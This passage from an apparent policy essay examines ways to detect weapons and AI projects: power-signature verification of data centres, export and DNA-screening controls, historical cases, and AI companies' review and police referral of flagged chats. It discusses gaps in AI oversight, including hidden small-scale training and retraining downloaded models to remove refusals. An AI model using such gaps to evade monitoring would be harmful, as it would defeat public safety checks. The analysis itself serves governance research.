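Few of the technical layers are ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that, with a serious effort, governments could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years. They would have to install special monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides could trust to check confidential work. Scher and Thiergart also expect most of the methods to need years of research, but argue that physical inspections could often replace them.

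Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner because they need no new technology. They can also reveal a site that inspectors do not know about, which a power meter in a declared data centre cannot. Large AI projects need many engineers, technicians and builders, any of whom might talk. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation in a given year, a secret project with 20 insiders would have an 18 per cent chance of exposure that year. With 200 insiders, the chance would be 87 per cent.

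Real insiders are not independent, because a government would choose people it trusted, tell most of them little, and punish anyone who talked. The 87 per cent is therefore probably too high for a state project, and Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective these layers are. Still, people close to the work helped expose the nuclear sites in Syria and Iran, and a protected way to report a violation would cost little compared with replacing millions of chips.

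### From a city's power to a house's

Every method so far works best on large projects, but a model of a given ability costs less to train each year. Researchers find algorithms that reach that ability with less computing, and newer chips do more computing per watt.

A simple calculation shows how quickly the power signature could shrink. Start with a 150-megawatt run and keep its ability and duration the same. If algorithms improve by a factor *a* each year and chips by a factor *c*, then after *t* years:

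power needed = 150 megawatts ÷ (*a* × *c*)ᵗ

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives a rough value for *c*. In September 2026 the whole site had about 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028. Computing power per megawatt would then rise by a factor of 2.7 in two years, or about 1.65 a year. This is a projection for one site with several generations of chips, so the industry average may differ.

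The pace of algorithmic progress is harder to measure, so the table includes several assumed rates. It also uses an assumed average power draw of 1 kilowatt for an American house and 10 kilowatts for a small shop.

| Assumed yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly gain from chips | Years to reach a shop's power use | Years to reach a house's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.65 times | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| 3 times | 1.65 times | 6.0 | 7.5 |
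| 2 times | 1.65 times | 8.1 | 10.0 |
| 3 times | None | 8.8 | 10.8 |
| None | 1.65 times | 19.2 | 23.8 |

With a threefold gain from algorithms, a run that once needed a city's electricity would need only a house's after seven and a half years. Site monitoring would start to fail much sooner. Power use would fall to 10 megawatts in less than two years, though a site would still need large and fairly unusual cooling equipment at that level. After about four and a half years, it would fall to 100 kilowatts, and ordinary air conditioning could remove the heat.

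These dates assume that gains continue at the same rate while power falls 150,000-fold, so they are not forecasts. A given ability may require some minimum amount of computing, however good the algorithm. Finding better algorithms also takes experiments, many of which need large computers, so an agreement that restricted those computers might slow the gains. It could also limit the research itself, but that would be much harder to monitor.

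The most advanced AI project in the world should become easier to find, at least while its owners keep expanding it. Builders of the leading projects have used gains in chip efficiency to train more capable models on still more chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that the computing behind the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010. If chips do 1.65 times as much per watt each year, the power needed for the largest run still grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

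Whether this is reassuring depends on what makes a model dangerous. If the danger comes from being well ahead of everyone else, inspectors can concentrate on the largest sites. If it comes from a fixed ability, such as helping someone design a weapon, inspectors would have to look for smaller projects every year. Running thousands of copies of a model at once would still require many chips, which offers some protection, but a single copy might be enough for some kinds of harm.

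Astral Codex Ten argues that once a university's computers can train a dangerous model, countries could no longer verify an agreement without trusting each other, because anyone could hide a few machines. Preventing that entirely might require authoritarian measures or slower economic growth. The Plan A forecasters therefore see that point as a deadline, and their plan aims to use the time an agreement provides to make AI safe.

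A cap on training runs would also have to fall as algorithms improved. If algorithms improved threefold a year, a cap that began at 100,000 chips running for three months would have to drop to about 410 chips of the same type after five years to keep the same abilities out of reach. Inspectors who had started with a few hundred very large sites would then have to account for every university and company that owned a few racks of servers.

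## What purchases and payments reveal

Most weapons projects have to buy something, so investigators can sometimes find them by watching sales. Transaction monitoring falls between watching places and watching people, because it starts with an item or a payment but usually identifies someone.

### From a list of goods to an investigation

Governments typically start by listing goods that could help someone make a weapon. For dual-use equipment, the list usually sets a technical threshold, so that it covers unusually capable pumps but not ordinary ones. Anyone selling a listed item must check who the customer is and what the item is for, and may need a licence before shipping it.

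If an order makes no sense for the stated use, the seller reports it, ideally even after refusing the sale, because the customer may try another company. One supplier might receive an odd enquiry about high-strength steel and another an odd enquiry about vacuum pumps. Only an office that receives both reports can notice that the enquiries came from the same trading company.

Banks also report suspicious payments. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, most of them about fraud, money laundering and other ordinary crime. A bank also knows less than a supplier, because it can see that a customer paid a chemical company but usually not what the customer bought.

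### Explosives ingredients in Europe

The European Union applies this kind of control to chemicals that people can turn into home-made explosives. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) restricts sales of the most dangerous ones to the general public, and has separate articles on checking customers and on reporting suspicious transactions, disappearances and thefts. Sellers must report a suspicious order to a national contact point within 24 hours, and the duty also applies to online marketplaces.

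Each country decides whether to ban sales to the public or allow them under licence. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists bans in 17 of 28 countries, while Sweden licenses four substances and Portugal one. The contact points also vary. Austria's is a police unit that specialises in drug ingredients. Germany has sixteen, one for each state, so a pattern that crosses state borders will show up only if the offices share their reports.

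The public record does not show how many plots the regulation has stopped. The Commission lists five attacks between 2015 and 2019 in which terrorists used home-made explosives, including the Paris attacks and the Manchester bombing. All five happened under an earlier, weaker regulation, which the current one replaced in February 2021. The attacks show that determined people could still get the ingredients under the old rules, but not how many others gave up or were caught. The Commission was still evaluating the new rules in late 2025.

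A better documented case from Norway shows that a report may not lead to an investigation. In late 2010 the Norwegian customs service, which was taking part in an international project to track explosives ingredients, sent the security police a list of several dozen people who had bought chemicals from a Polish supplier. One of them was Anders Behring Breivik, who had spent about 120 kroner (roughly $20). Nobody investigated him before July 2011, when he killed 77 people with a bomb and guns.

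The official commission on the attacks concluded that the security police could have become aware of Breivik beforehand with better working methods, but it found no grounds to say that they could and should have stopped him. That seems fair, because although the monitoring had worked as designed and picked a future attacker out of a population of nearly five million, his order was legal and tiny, and nothing on the list distinguished him from the other customers. To learn more, the police would have had to look into the lives of everyone on the list.

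### The Khan network

Transaction monitoring should work much better for nuclear equipment, because few companies make it and few customers need it. The main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and agreed on a list of goods to control. In 1992 they added a second list, covering dual-use goods, after inspectors discovered how much Iraq had bought from Western companies.

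Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani engineer whose smuggled equipment later turned up in Iran, put these controls to their hardest test. In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the European enrichment company. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and a good knowledge of which firms supplied the parts.

Purchases revealed Pakistan's nuclear programme early. In 1978 a British member of parliament, Frank Allaun, asked the government about an English company that was selling Pakistan inverters, which control the speed of electric motors. The order was supposedly for a textile mill, but Britain used similar inverters in its own enrichment plant. The government tightened its export controls, but some of the inverters had already been delivered, and Pakistan went on to build its centrifuges.

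Khan then went from buying to selling, and from the late 1980s his network supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. It used trading companies in Dubai and workshops in several countries, including a Malaysian factory whose managers said they had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Malaysia did not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and each exporting country could see at most its own share of the trade.

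In October 2003 American and allied officials had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to Italy, where they removed containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. They knew which ship to stop largely because American and British intelligence had spent years penetrating the network supplying the parts and had recruited at least one person inside it. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later. Its purchase records then helped inspectors trace suppliers elsewhere.

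So the trade data produced a warning in 1978 and good evidence after 2003, but informants contributed most to breaking up the network. Governments have since closed some of the gaps. In 2004 the UN Security Council required every state to have export controls, and the IAEA set up a unit to analyse nuclear trade. Companies in some countries now voluntarily tell the unit about suspicious enquiries, including ones they turned down. The rules need repeated revision, and in June 2026 the European Commission (2026) announced an overall evaluation of the EU's controls on dual-use exports.

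Export controls also become less useful as a country learns to make its own parts. If Kemp is right that nearly all states could now build basic centrifuges, a careful programme might avoid ordering anything distinctive. It would still have to buy ordinary metal and machine tools, but every country with a car industry buys these too, so the purchases would not stand out.

### Checking orders for DNA

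Companies that make synthetic DNA are better placed than a seller of steel to spot a dangerous order, because the order itself can reveal what the product does. The customer sends a DNA sequence, and before making it, the company can use software to check for matches with dangerous pathogens and toxins. If there is a match, staff check whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want the DNA, as a vaccine researcher may well have.

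In 2006, journalists exposed the need for such checks by buying a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that had not properly vetted them. Many large companies then began screening voluntarily. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describe the resulting industry consortium, which agreed on common standards partly to stop customers from trying one company after another until one agreed to sell. By 2024, the major providers commonly screened orders, but smaller ones did so inconsistently.

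Governments have moved slowly from advice towards law. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| | Main rule | Who must follow it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Buy only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers | Recipients of federal life-sciences funding | Issued in November 2026, fully in force from October 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Guidance on screening orders and customers | Nobody, as it is voluntary | Published in October 2024; ministers are considering a law |
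| European Union | Mandatory screening | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | Proposed in December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 |

The American policy replaces a 2024 framework in which suppliers largely attested to their own compliance. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards for the screening software and verify it, and suppliers will have to keep records for at least eight years. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, adds that flagged orders will go to federal authorities such as the FBI. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

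The policy applies only where there is federal funding. An estimated 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens has none, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Suppliers may screen every customer because it is simpler than running two systems, but a company that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening. Large American suppliers have endorsed a law for the whole market, which would stop competitors from undercutting them by skipping the checks. One such bill, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would have the Commerce Department write binding rules. Neither it nor a similar bill in the House had passed by mid-November.

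Britain cannot enforce its guidance for suppliers. The guidance asks them to verify the customer's identity for every order and request updated details every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reports that ministers were considering legally requiring suppliers to establish that customers are legitimate and to report red flags to the authorities.

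The European rules would be the strictest of the three, with fines of up to 5 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue, but they are still only a proposal. Health ministers first debated it in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*.

One country's rules can influence companies elsewhere. The United States buys roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA, and Mehta and Hopkins think American requirements could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders, because foreign suppliers want American customers. That estimate looks too high for the November policy, which excludes private buyers. China has no national rules, but some of its largest suppliers have joined the industry consortium and attest that they screen.

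No foiled plot is publicly known to have started with a flagged DNA order, so the case for screening depends on reasoning and tests. Screening also has technical gaps, some of which AI design tools may widen. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), Monrad and colleagues at the funder Sentinel Bio set goals for 2030 that suggest how much screening still has to improve. They want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

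### A DNA printer in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesiser, which makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory, weakens transaction monitoring because one purchase can replace many separate DNA orders. The manufacturer learns who bought the machine, but without further controls nobody outside the laboratory learns what it makes. Bostrom's suggestion of a few closely monitored DNA providers assumes that most people would not own a synthesiser.

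The American policy deals with this by requiring new synthesisers to refuse any job that a verified screening service has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Wang (王, 2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report on the policy, quotes Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, who is concerned about the many machines already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but does not require them to.

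A synthesiser that needs approval from a screening service before every job protects against more than a check at the point of sale could, but it also reveals more about its users. A sales record shows that a laboratory owns a synthesiser, while the screening service receives a continuous record of what the laboratory's scientists are making. This is still narrower than a camera on each scientist, since the service receives only sequences, but it is closer to monitoring people than to collecting customs forms.

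### Thirty-nine tonnes of growth medium

Purchases exposed Iraq's biological weapons programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq told the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), the inspectors charged with disarming it, that it had done only a little defensive research. Satellite images and visits to suspect sites did not disprove this.

By early 1995 the inspectors had a lead about Iraq's imports of growth medium. They obtained sales records from the foreign suppliers and their governments, which showed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes in 1988 alone. Iraq said its hospitals needed the medium to diagnose infections. But Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the imports would have lasted almost two centuries, and the medium keeps for only a few years. Much of it had also arrived in large drums, whereas hospital laboratories use small packs.

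The inspectors could find only about 22 tonnes. Iraq had no convincing explanation for the remaining 17, and on 1 July 1995 it admitted that it had produced biological agents. It admitted putting them into weapons only in August, after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan.

The discovery of Iraq's purchases of growth medium is probably the clearest success for transaction monitoring in the history of biological weapons. Growth medium is harmless and common, but almost nobody buys it by the tonne, and the suppliers had kept records that Iraq could not alter. But the discovery came seven years after the purchases and depended on powers that the Security Council had imposed on a defeated country. A laboratory-sized project would not have stood out, because it would have ordered no more medium than a hospital does.

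### Castor seeds in Cologne

The German police stopped a much smaller project in time. On 12 June 2018 they searched a flat in a Cologne tower block and arrested a Tunisian man, Sief Allah H., who had made a small amount of the poison ricin from castor seeds. He had bought more than 3,000 of the seeds. In 2020 a court in Düsseldorf sentenced him to ten years in prison, and it later convicted his wife.

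Castor seeds are legal, and gardeners grow the plant for its leaves. An order for thousands of seeds from someone living in a flat is much harder to explain. Press reports said that an American intelligence agency had noticed one such buyer's online purchases and warned Germany.

The public does not know how the agency learned of the purchases. Prosecutors said that he had tried twice in 2017 to travel to Syria to join Islamic State and was in contact with its supporters. If the agency was looking for unusually large orders of seeds, then monitoring goods uncovered the plot. If it was already watching him or the people he wrote to, the purchase only revealed what he was planning. The second explanation seems at least as likely, since a retailer has little reason to report a sale of seeds.

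### Attacks that cost very little

Official inquiries have found that many attackers spend too little to stand out. The American commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 estimated that they cost $400,000 to $500,000, or $21,000 to $26,000 for each of the 19 hijackers. The money paid for flight lessons, travel and living expenses over nearly two years. No bank filed a suspicious activity report about any of the hijackers before the attacks, and the commission's staff thought their transactions had given the banks little reason to file one.

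The suicide bombings in London on 7 July 2005, which killed 52 people, cost under £8,000 in total, including overseas trips, rent and car hire, according to an estimate in the British government's official account. The bombers appear to have paid for everything themselves. Most of the money came from one of them, who had an ordinary job history, several bank accounts and a £10,000 personal loan.

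A lone attacker leaves even less for a bank to see, because he has no accomplices to send money to. New Zealand's Royal Commission on the 2019 Christchurch mosque shootings found that the gunman had lived on money from his father, and that the authorities could not plausibly have detected his preparations except by chance.

These attackers used aircraft, home-made bombs and guns, so the figures are little guide to the cost of a weapon that could kill millions. Aum Shinrikyo's sarin plant cost a fortune and required more than 100 tons of chemicals. But the figures do suggest that payment records alone could not reveal small projects, since £8,000 spent over several months looks the same as paying for a kitchen renovation.

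### When watching sales works

The successful cases were possible because few companies sold the item, few customers had an innocent use for it in that quantity, and the item itself gave some indication of its purpose. AI chips meet the first condition well, which is why so many proposals for AI agreements begin with chip sales. The table applies all three conditions to the goods discussed here.

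| Item | Sellers | Innocent buyers | What an order reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge parts | Few, though more workshops can now make them | Very few | A good deal, if the seller recognises the part |
| Growth medium by the tonne | Few | Few large manufacturers | Large-scale growth of microbes, but not which ones |
| Synthetic DNA | Many, with a few large ones | Many laboratories | The sequence itself |
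| Castor seeds by the thousand | Many | Few outside farming and the seed trade | Little, without knowing the buyer |
| Explosives ingredients | Very many | Very many | Almost nothing |

A large order can make a common product distinctive, as it did with growth medium. This helps detect weapons preparation by armies and large factories. It helps much less with microbes, which multiply after the purchase, or with weapons that need only small amounts of ordinary goods. Almost everyone buys the materials for Bostrom's imaginary bomb of glass, metal and a battery, so purchase records would not single out a builder.

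### Joining up innocent purchases

Investigators could try to narrow the search by looking for combinations of purchases. Suppose a weapon needs six ordinary products, and a tenth of households buy each one in a given year. If the purchases are independent, one household in a million buys all six (0.1⁶). In a country of 30 million households, that leaves 30 to investigate, which a police force could manage.

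To find those 30, somebody has to record who bought each product. The share of households that buy at least one of the six is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47 per cent, so the database would cover about 14 million households. Shops would also have to ask for identification for products that people now buy with cash. The true number of matches would be higher than 30, perhaps much higher, because real purchases are not independent. For example, someone restoring an old house may buy all six products in a weekend.

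Cryptography could hide most of the names. The method Segal and colleagues designed for phone records would, in principle, reveal only the households on all six lists. But someone would still have to collect the lists, and the police would know only what the 30 had bought. To tell the house restorer from the bomber, they would look at messages, searches and friends.

The more ordinary the ingredients, the more products the system has to track before a combination becomes rare, so it records more of each customer's life. A check on one centrifuge part can be limited to that part, but a year of a household's purchases shows how its members live, whatever investigators were looking for.

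## When preparation is mental or digital

A purchase involves an object that somebody has to sell and deliver. But thinking about a weapon requires no object, and designing one on a laptop leaves some files and uses about as much electricity as a light bulb.

Site monitoring stops being useful once the remaining steps have no physical effects that distinguish them from ordinary activity. A nuclear project never reaches that point, because its builders always need plutonium or highly enriched uranium. A malicious software project is at that point from the start, so inspectors have nothing to look for.

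### How the traces run out

In some projects only the planning is digital. In the mid-1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked three young physicists, who had no access to secret weapons data, to design a nuclear bomb. Within about three years they produced a design the laboratory judged credible. An outsider would have seen only a few physicists reading and calculating. But a country with the same design would still have to make the nuclear material, which would give inspectors another chance to detect the project. The DNA sequence of a dangerous virus is also harmless as a file, but inspectors would be less likely to detect the work that follows, because a small laboratory making a biological weapon is hard to tell from an ordinary one.

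In other projects the weapon is code, and nothing physical has to be built. In May 2000 an email worm called ILOVEYOU spread to millions of computers within days. Investigators used an internet provider's records to trace it to a flat in Manila and a computing student, Onel de Guzman, who admitted many years later that he had written it. He had needed only a computer and an internet connection, and outsiders could not have noticed any sign of his work before the attack.

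Some malicious code needs a physical test site. Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, targeted specific machinery, and The New York Times reported that Israel had tested it on real centrifuges. But most targets are ordinary computers, and an attacker can test code for those at home. Training a dangerous AI model may take a data centre that satellites can photograph, but a copy of the finished model is a file that may fit on a portable drive.

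Finally, an attacker may build a physical weapon entirely from common goods, as many car bombers have done. Bostrom's hypothetical "easy nukes" are the extreme case. A sniffer dog might well find the weapon in the garage where it is being assembled, but the police would see nothing from outside to suggest searching there.

| What the attacker still has to do | What others could still notice | Late chance of detection at a site |
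|---|---|---|
| Make or obtain a rare material | Production, special purchases, tests | Yes |
| Finish and release code | Files, network traffic, conversations | No |
| Assemble common goods | Ordinary purchases, searches, conversations | Only if something else leads police to the address |

Anyone who wants to stop an attack that uses code or common goods therefore has to learn about it from what the attacker writes, reads or tells other people.

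### Four places to look

Investigators can find digital work on the attacker's device, at a service provider, on the network between the two, or through someone the attacker knows.

A device usually holds the most evidence, but police normally need a suspect before they can seize it. A service provider, such as an email or AI company, can often process everything its customers type, so it can look for dangerous activity without a suspect. An internet provider can see which services a customer contacts, when, and how much data passes, but encryption usually hides the content. Friends, relatives and colleagues may learn of a plan that the attacker never types.

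How much these sources reveal about someone's use of AI depends on where the model runs. A *hosted* model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, runs on the provider's computers, so every question and answer passes through them, while a *downloaded* model runs on the user's own machine.

| | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Chat history, if the user can open it there | The model itself, and any chats the user saved |
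| Provider | The conversation | Nothing after the download |
| Network | Contact with the service, and its timing | The download, then nothing |
| Associates | Whatever the user tells or shows them | The same |

The largest downloadable models need expensive hardware, but smaller ones run on a good home computer, which draws no more power than it would for a video game. Nobody reviews the conversations, and the owner can retrain the model, which may remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The developers are the last people who can reliably control what such a model will help with, and they can do so only before they release it.

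Downloading a model is also legal and common, so a record of the download is little evidence of weapons preparation. Many people run models at home because they want privacy, work with confidential files or enjoy tinkering. To find the rare dangerous user among them, a government would have to put monitoring software on private computers. That would come close to applying Bostrom's freedom tag to everything a person does on a screen.

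Hosted models also leave gaps in detection. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reports that hostile groups seldom use only one platform and may use different AI models at different stages of their work. Each provider then holds a fragment that may look harmless. AI companies could send their reports to one office, as suppliers of export-controlled goods can, but a report about a private conversation reveals much more about a person than a report about an order for vacuum pumps.

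### Who reads a flagged conversation

OpenAI described its system in *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026). Software scans what people type and how they behave, using classifiers (programs trained to sort text into categories), AI models that reason about the content, and lists of known illegal files. When it flags something, trained staff review the conversation alongside other messages and the account's past behaviour. They can dismiss the alert, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation, which assesses the risk against structured criteria.

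OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Mental health and behavioural experts advise on hard cases. The user need not have named a target, a method and a date, because people planning violence may never type all three. In an earlier announcement, quoted by Al-Sibai on the technology site Futurism, OpenAI wrote only that it "may refer" imminent threats to the police. Even that angered many users, who were concerned about their privacy.

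The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of staff who could not keep up with reading the disturbing material in millions of messages. One of them used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living.

OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. The company gave no baseline for comparison, as Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. It also did not break the figure down, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), so outsiders cannot tell how many cases involved weapons or how many led to an arrest. OpenAI plans to publish regular reports from early 2027.

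Police can also ask OpenAI for data. Under a policy adopted in January 2026, the company hands over data only in response to a valid legal demand, or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. OpenAI therefore volunteered more cases in three months than governments had brought to it in those two categories in the previous six. Provider review is now a source of new suspects as well as a way of answering police requests.

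Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has a similar system but has published less about when it calls the police. Its usage policy, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Safeguards Team Monitoring and Enforcement*, assigns detection to a Safeguards Team, which may block or alter Claude's answers and suspend accounts. A privacy policy in force since 8 July 2026 lets the company share conversations with the authorities if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary for purposes that include preventing serious harm to people or property. *Anthropic's new privacy policy* (2026), a critical post on the forum LessWrong, sets out the clause. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the July changes cover only consumer accounts, and businesses and developers have separate terms.

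The clause permits but does not require a report. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, writes that Anthropic voluntarily reported two conversations to the police within six weeks, one from a user who had allegedly threatened its chief executive. He found no published threshold for either decision.

Both companies also search for images of child sexual abuse, and this search is much closer to Garfinkel's bomb-sniffing dog. Software computes a file's digital fingerprint and compares it with those of known images, so the search normally reveals nothing about an ordinary photograph. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports about child safety to the American clearing house in the first half of 2026. Weapons preparation has no equivalent list of known material to check against. A question about a poison could come from a novelist, a worried parent or a poisoner, and a reviewer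 has to read the surrounding conversation to guess which.

### What the chats revealed, and when

Five attacks or alleged plots from 2025 and 2026 show how differently this evidence can turn out.

| Case | What the user had typed | When police received it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Questions about explosives and where to buy them | After the attack | The bomber died and seven people were injured |
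| Palm Springs, May 2025 | Questions about explosives | After the attack | The bomber died and four people were injured |
| Tumbler Ridge, February 2026 | Scenarios involving gun violence, flagged in June 2025 | After the attack | Eight people killed |
| Florida, May 2026 | A plan to kill a former girlfriend | About six days before the arrest | Probation |
| Brazil, June 2026 | Alleged plans to kill a son and attack others | At least three days before the arrest | No charges by mid-September |

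In Las Vegas, a soldier, Matthew Livelsberger, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck packed with fuel and fireworks, which then exploded outside a hotel. Five days earlier he had asked ChatGPT about an explosive, how much of it he could legally buy and where he could find supplies along his route. According to The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), an OpenAI investigator looked for his account only after the police had identified him. Detectives used the logs to reconstruct the plan, but the logs did not help prevent the explosion. OpenAI then set up an internal channel for referring worrying accounts to its investigators.

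In Palm Springs, California, Guy Bartkus set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic. The FBI later found that he had asked an AI chat application, which its court filing did not name, about explosives. Prosecutors also accused another man of sending him about 270 pounds of an explosives ingredient in the months before the attack. Nobody acted on the chat or the shipment in time. A shipment that size seems a better warning than the chat, since a question about explosives could be idle curiosity, and few people without a farm or a business need that much of the chemical.

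Provider review has come closest to stopping a mass killing in the case of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account. Staff reviewed the account and considered telling the police, but they judged that it showed no credible and imminent plan and banned it instead. Eight months later Van Rootselaar killed eight people, including children at a school.

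O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to the Canadian government that the company would refer the same account to the police under its newer criteria. She also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the killer's name became public. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, writes that the user kept using ChatGPT after the ban. Banning someone without telling anybody else may therefore be the worst option, because the company loses sight of a person it has just judged dangerous. It is less clear that a referral would have saved the victims, because by the time of the attack the police would have had an eight-month-old report about someone who had described no definite plan.

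The Florida case is the best evidence that a referral can help. Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old financial analyst, told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and described waiting for her outside her gym with flowers and a gun. 爱范儿's *第一个被AI报警抓进去的人* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site that draws on the Palm Beach Post, reports that OpenAI referred him and that the FBI passed the logs to the local sheriff about six days before his arrest on 29 May. Detectives compared the logs with texts he had sent her and concluded that the threat was credible. The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* reports that a court gave him eight years' probation, and dates the chat to March. If that date is right, his deadline had long passed when the police got the logs, which makes it harder to say that the arrest prevented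 a murder.

The Brazilian case is less clear. A 36-year-old farmer had exchanged messages with ChatGPT for almost two months. Police believe he planned to kill his eight-year-old son before 20 June, and investigators say he had also researched poisons, including ricin. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted Brazil, and officers arrested him on 19 June. They found four bottles of unidentified substances and a knotted rope. BBC News Mundo's *Peligrosa consulta hecha a Chatgpt provocó que la Policía lo detuviera* (2026) reports that he denies intending to harm the boy and spent 54 days in custody before delays in the investigation led to his release.

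His lawyer argues that he was talking nonsense to a chatbot. Under Brazilian law, preparing a crime is usually not itself a crime until the person begins to carry it out, so prosecutors need evidence of some concrete step. They were still waiting for forensic tests on the seized objects. In general, a conversation alone can't show that a plan was real, though the bottles might in this case.

Early reports led the police to two men before anyone was hurt, and may have saved lives. In the three attacks that took place, the police received the conversations only afterwards. Neither early report revealed a working weapon, and none of the five cases involved a weapon that could kill thousands. The outcomes of almost all of OpenAI's 200 or so referrals are unknown, so the published cases could be unusually good or bad examples.

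Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, wants the law to require AI companies to file suspicious-activity reports, as banks do. He thinks that the police should judge whether a threat is credible, and that a company may hesitate to volunteer evidence that its own product gave useful help. He also thinks a conversation is easier to interpret than a search query, which may be only a few words long. Sean Zadig, the security chief at Yahoo, replies that mandatory reporting could turn companies into agents of the government. In the United States, their searches might then violate the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, and courts could throw out the evidence. Marple's objection to leaving the decision with the company is convincing after Tumbler Ridge, but his remedy would work only if the police could handle the reports.

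Provider review monitors people on any reasonable definition, because it examines what identified account holders write and starts before anyone suspects them. It resembles Bostrom's Panopticon in outline, though the differences are still large. Users choose whether to type something, they can use another service or none, and a private company cannot arrest them. Those differences shrink if the company must report to the state and if people come to need AI for ordinary work.

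### Banning a line of research

A ban on research is the clearest test of whether a government can control preparation without watching people, because the banned activity is almost entirely thinking, writing and running code. Some advocates of limits on AI want such a ban. As algorithms improve, a dangerous model takes less power to train, so a limit on large data centres gradually loses its effect unless someone also slows that improvement.

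In November 2025 Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft agreement would cap training runs and ban research that advances towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or that makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors could interview people who have worked on AI, track their jobs and whereabouts, and place auditors in selected organisations.

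Scher and Thiergart argued earlier, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, that whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective and can check a wide range of claims. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is less confident about both. A secret data centre needs many insiders, but a research project may need only a few, which makes interviews less effective.

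Suppose 5,000 people could do the forbidden research, inspectors interview 500 of them at random each year, and any participant they question has a one in five chance of giving something away. Each participant then has a 2 per cent chance of exposing the project in a year:

- with 20 participants, the chance of exposure is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent
- with three participants, it is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6 per cent

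Inspectors might do better by choosing particular people to interview, such as well-known researchers who stop publishing or leave a job without explanation. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin to warn that others were probably working on a bomb. Such silence would be a weaker sign in AI, because leading companies already keep much of their work on algorithms secret.

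Experiments would still leave some physical evidence, because many ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one, and researchers need big computers to find out which. This gives inspectors some chance of catching violations of a research ban at a late stage, though less than they have under a nuclear agreement. But a team that only wanted to develop an idea and keep it until the rules collapsed could stay below any limit on hardware.

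In Bostrom's fictional story about Szilard, a ban on nuclear physics fails partly because a physicist abroad would find the secret independently. A ban on AI research would have the advantage that governments can explain the dangers of AI without revealing how to build it. Independent discovery would still be a problem, and may be a worse one in AI, since a useful change to an algorithm can be a few lines of code.

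### A profession or the public

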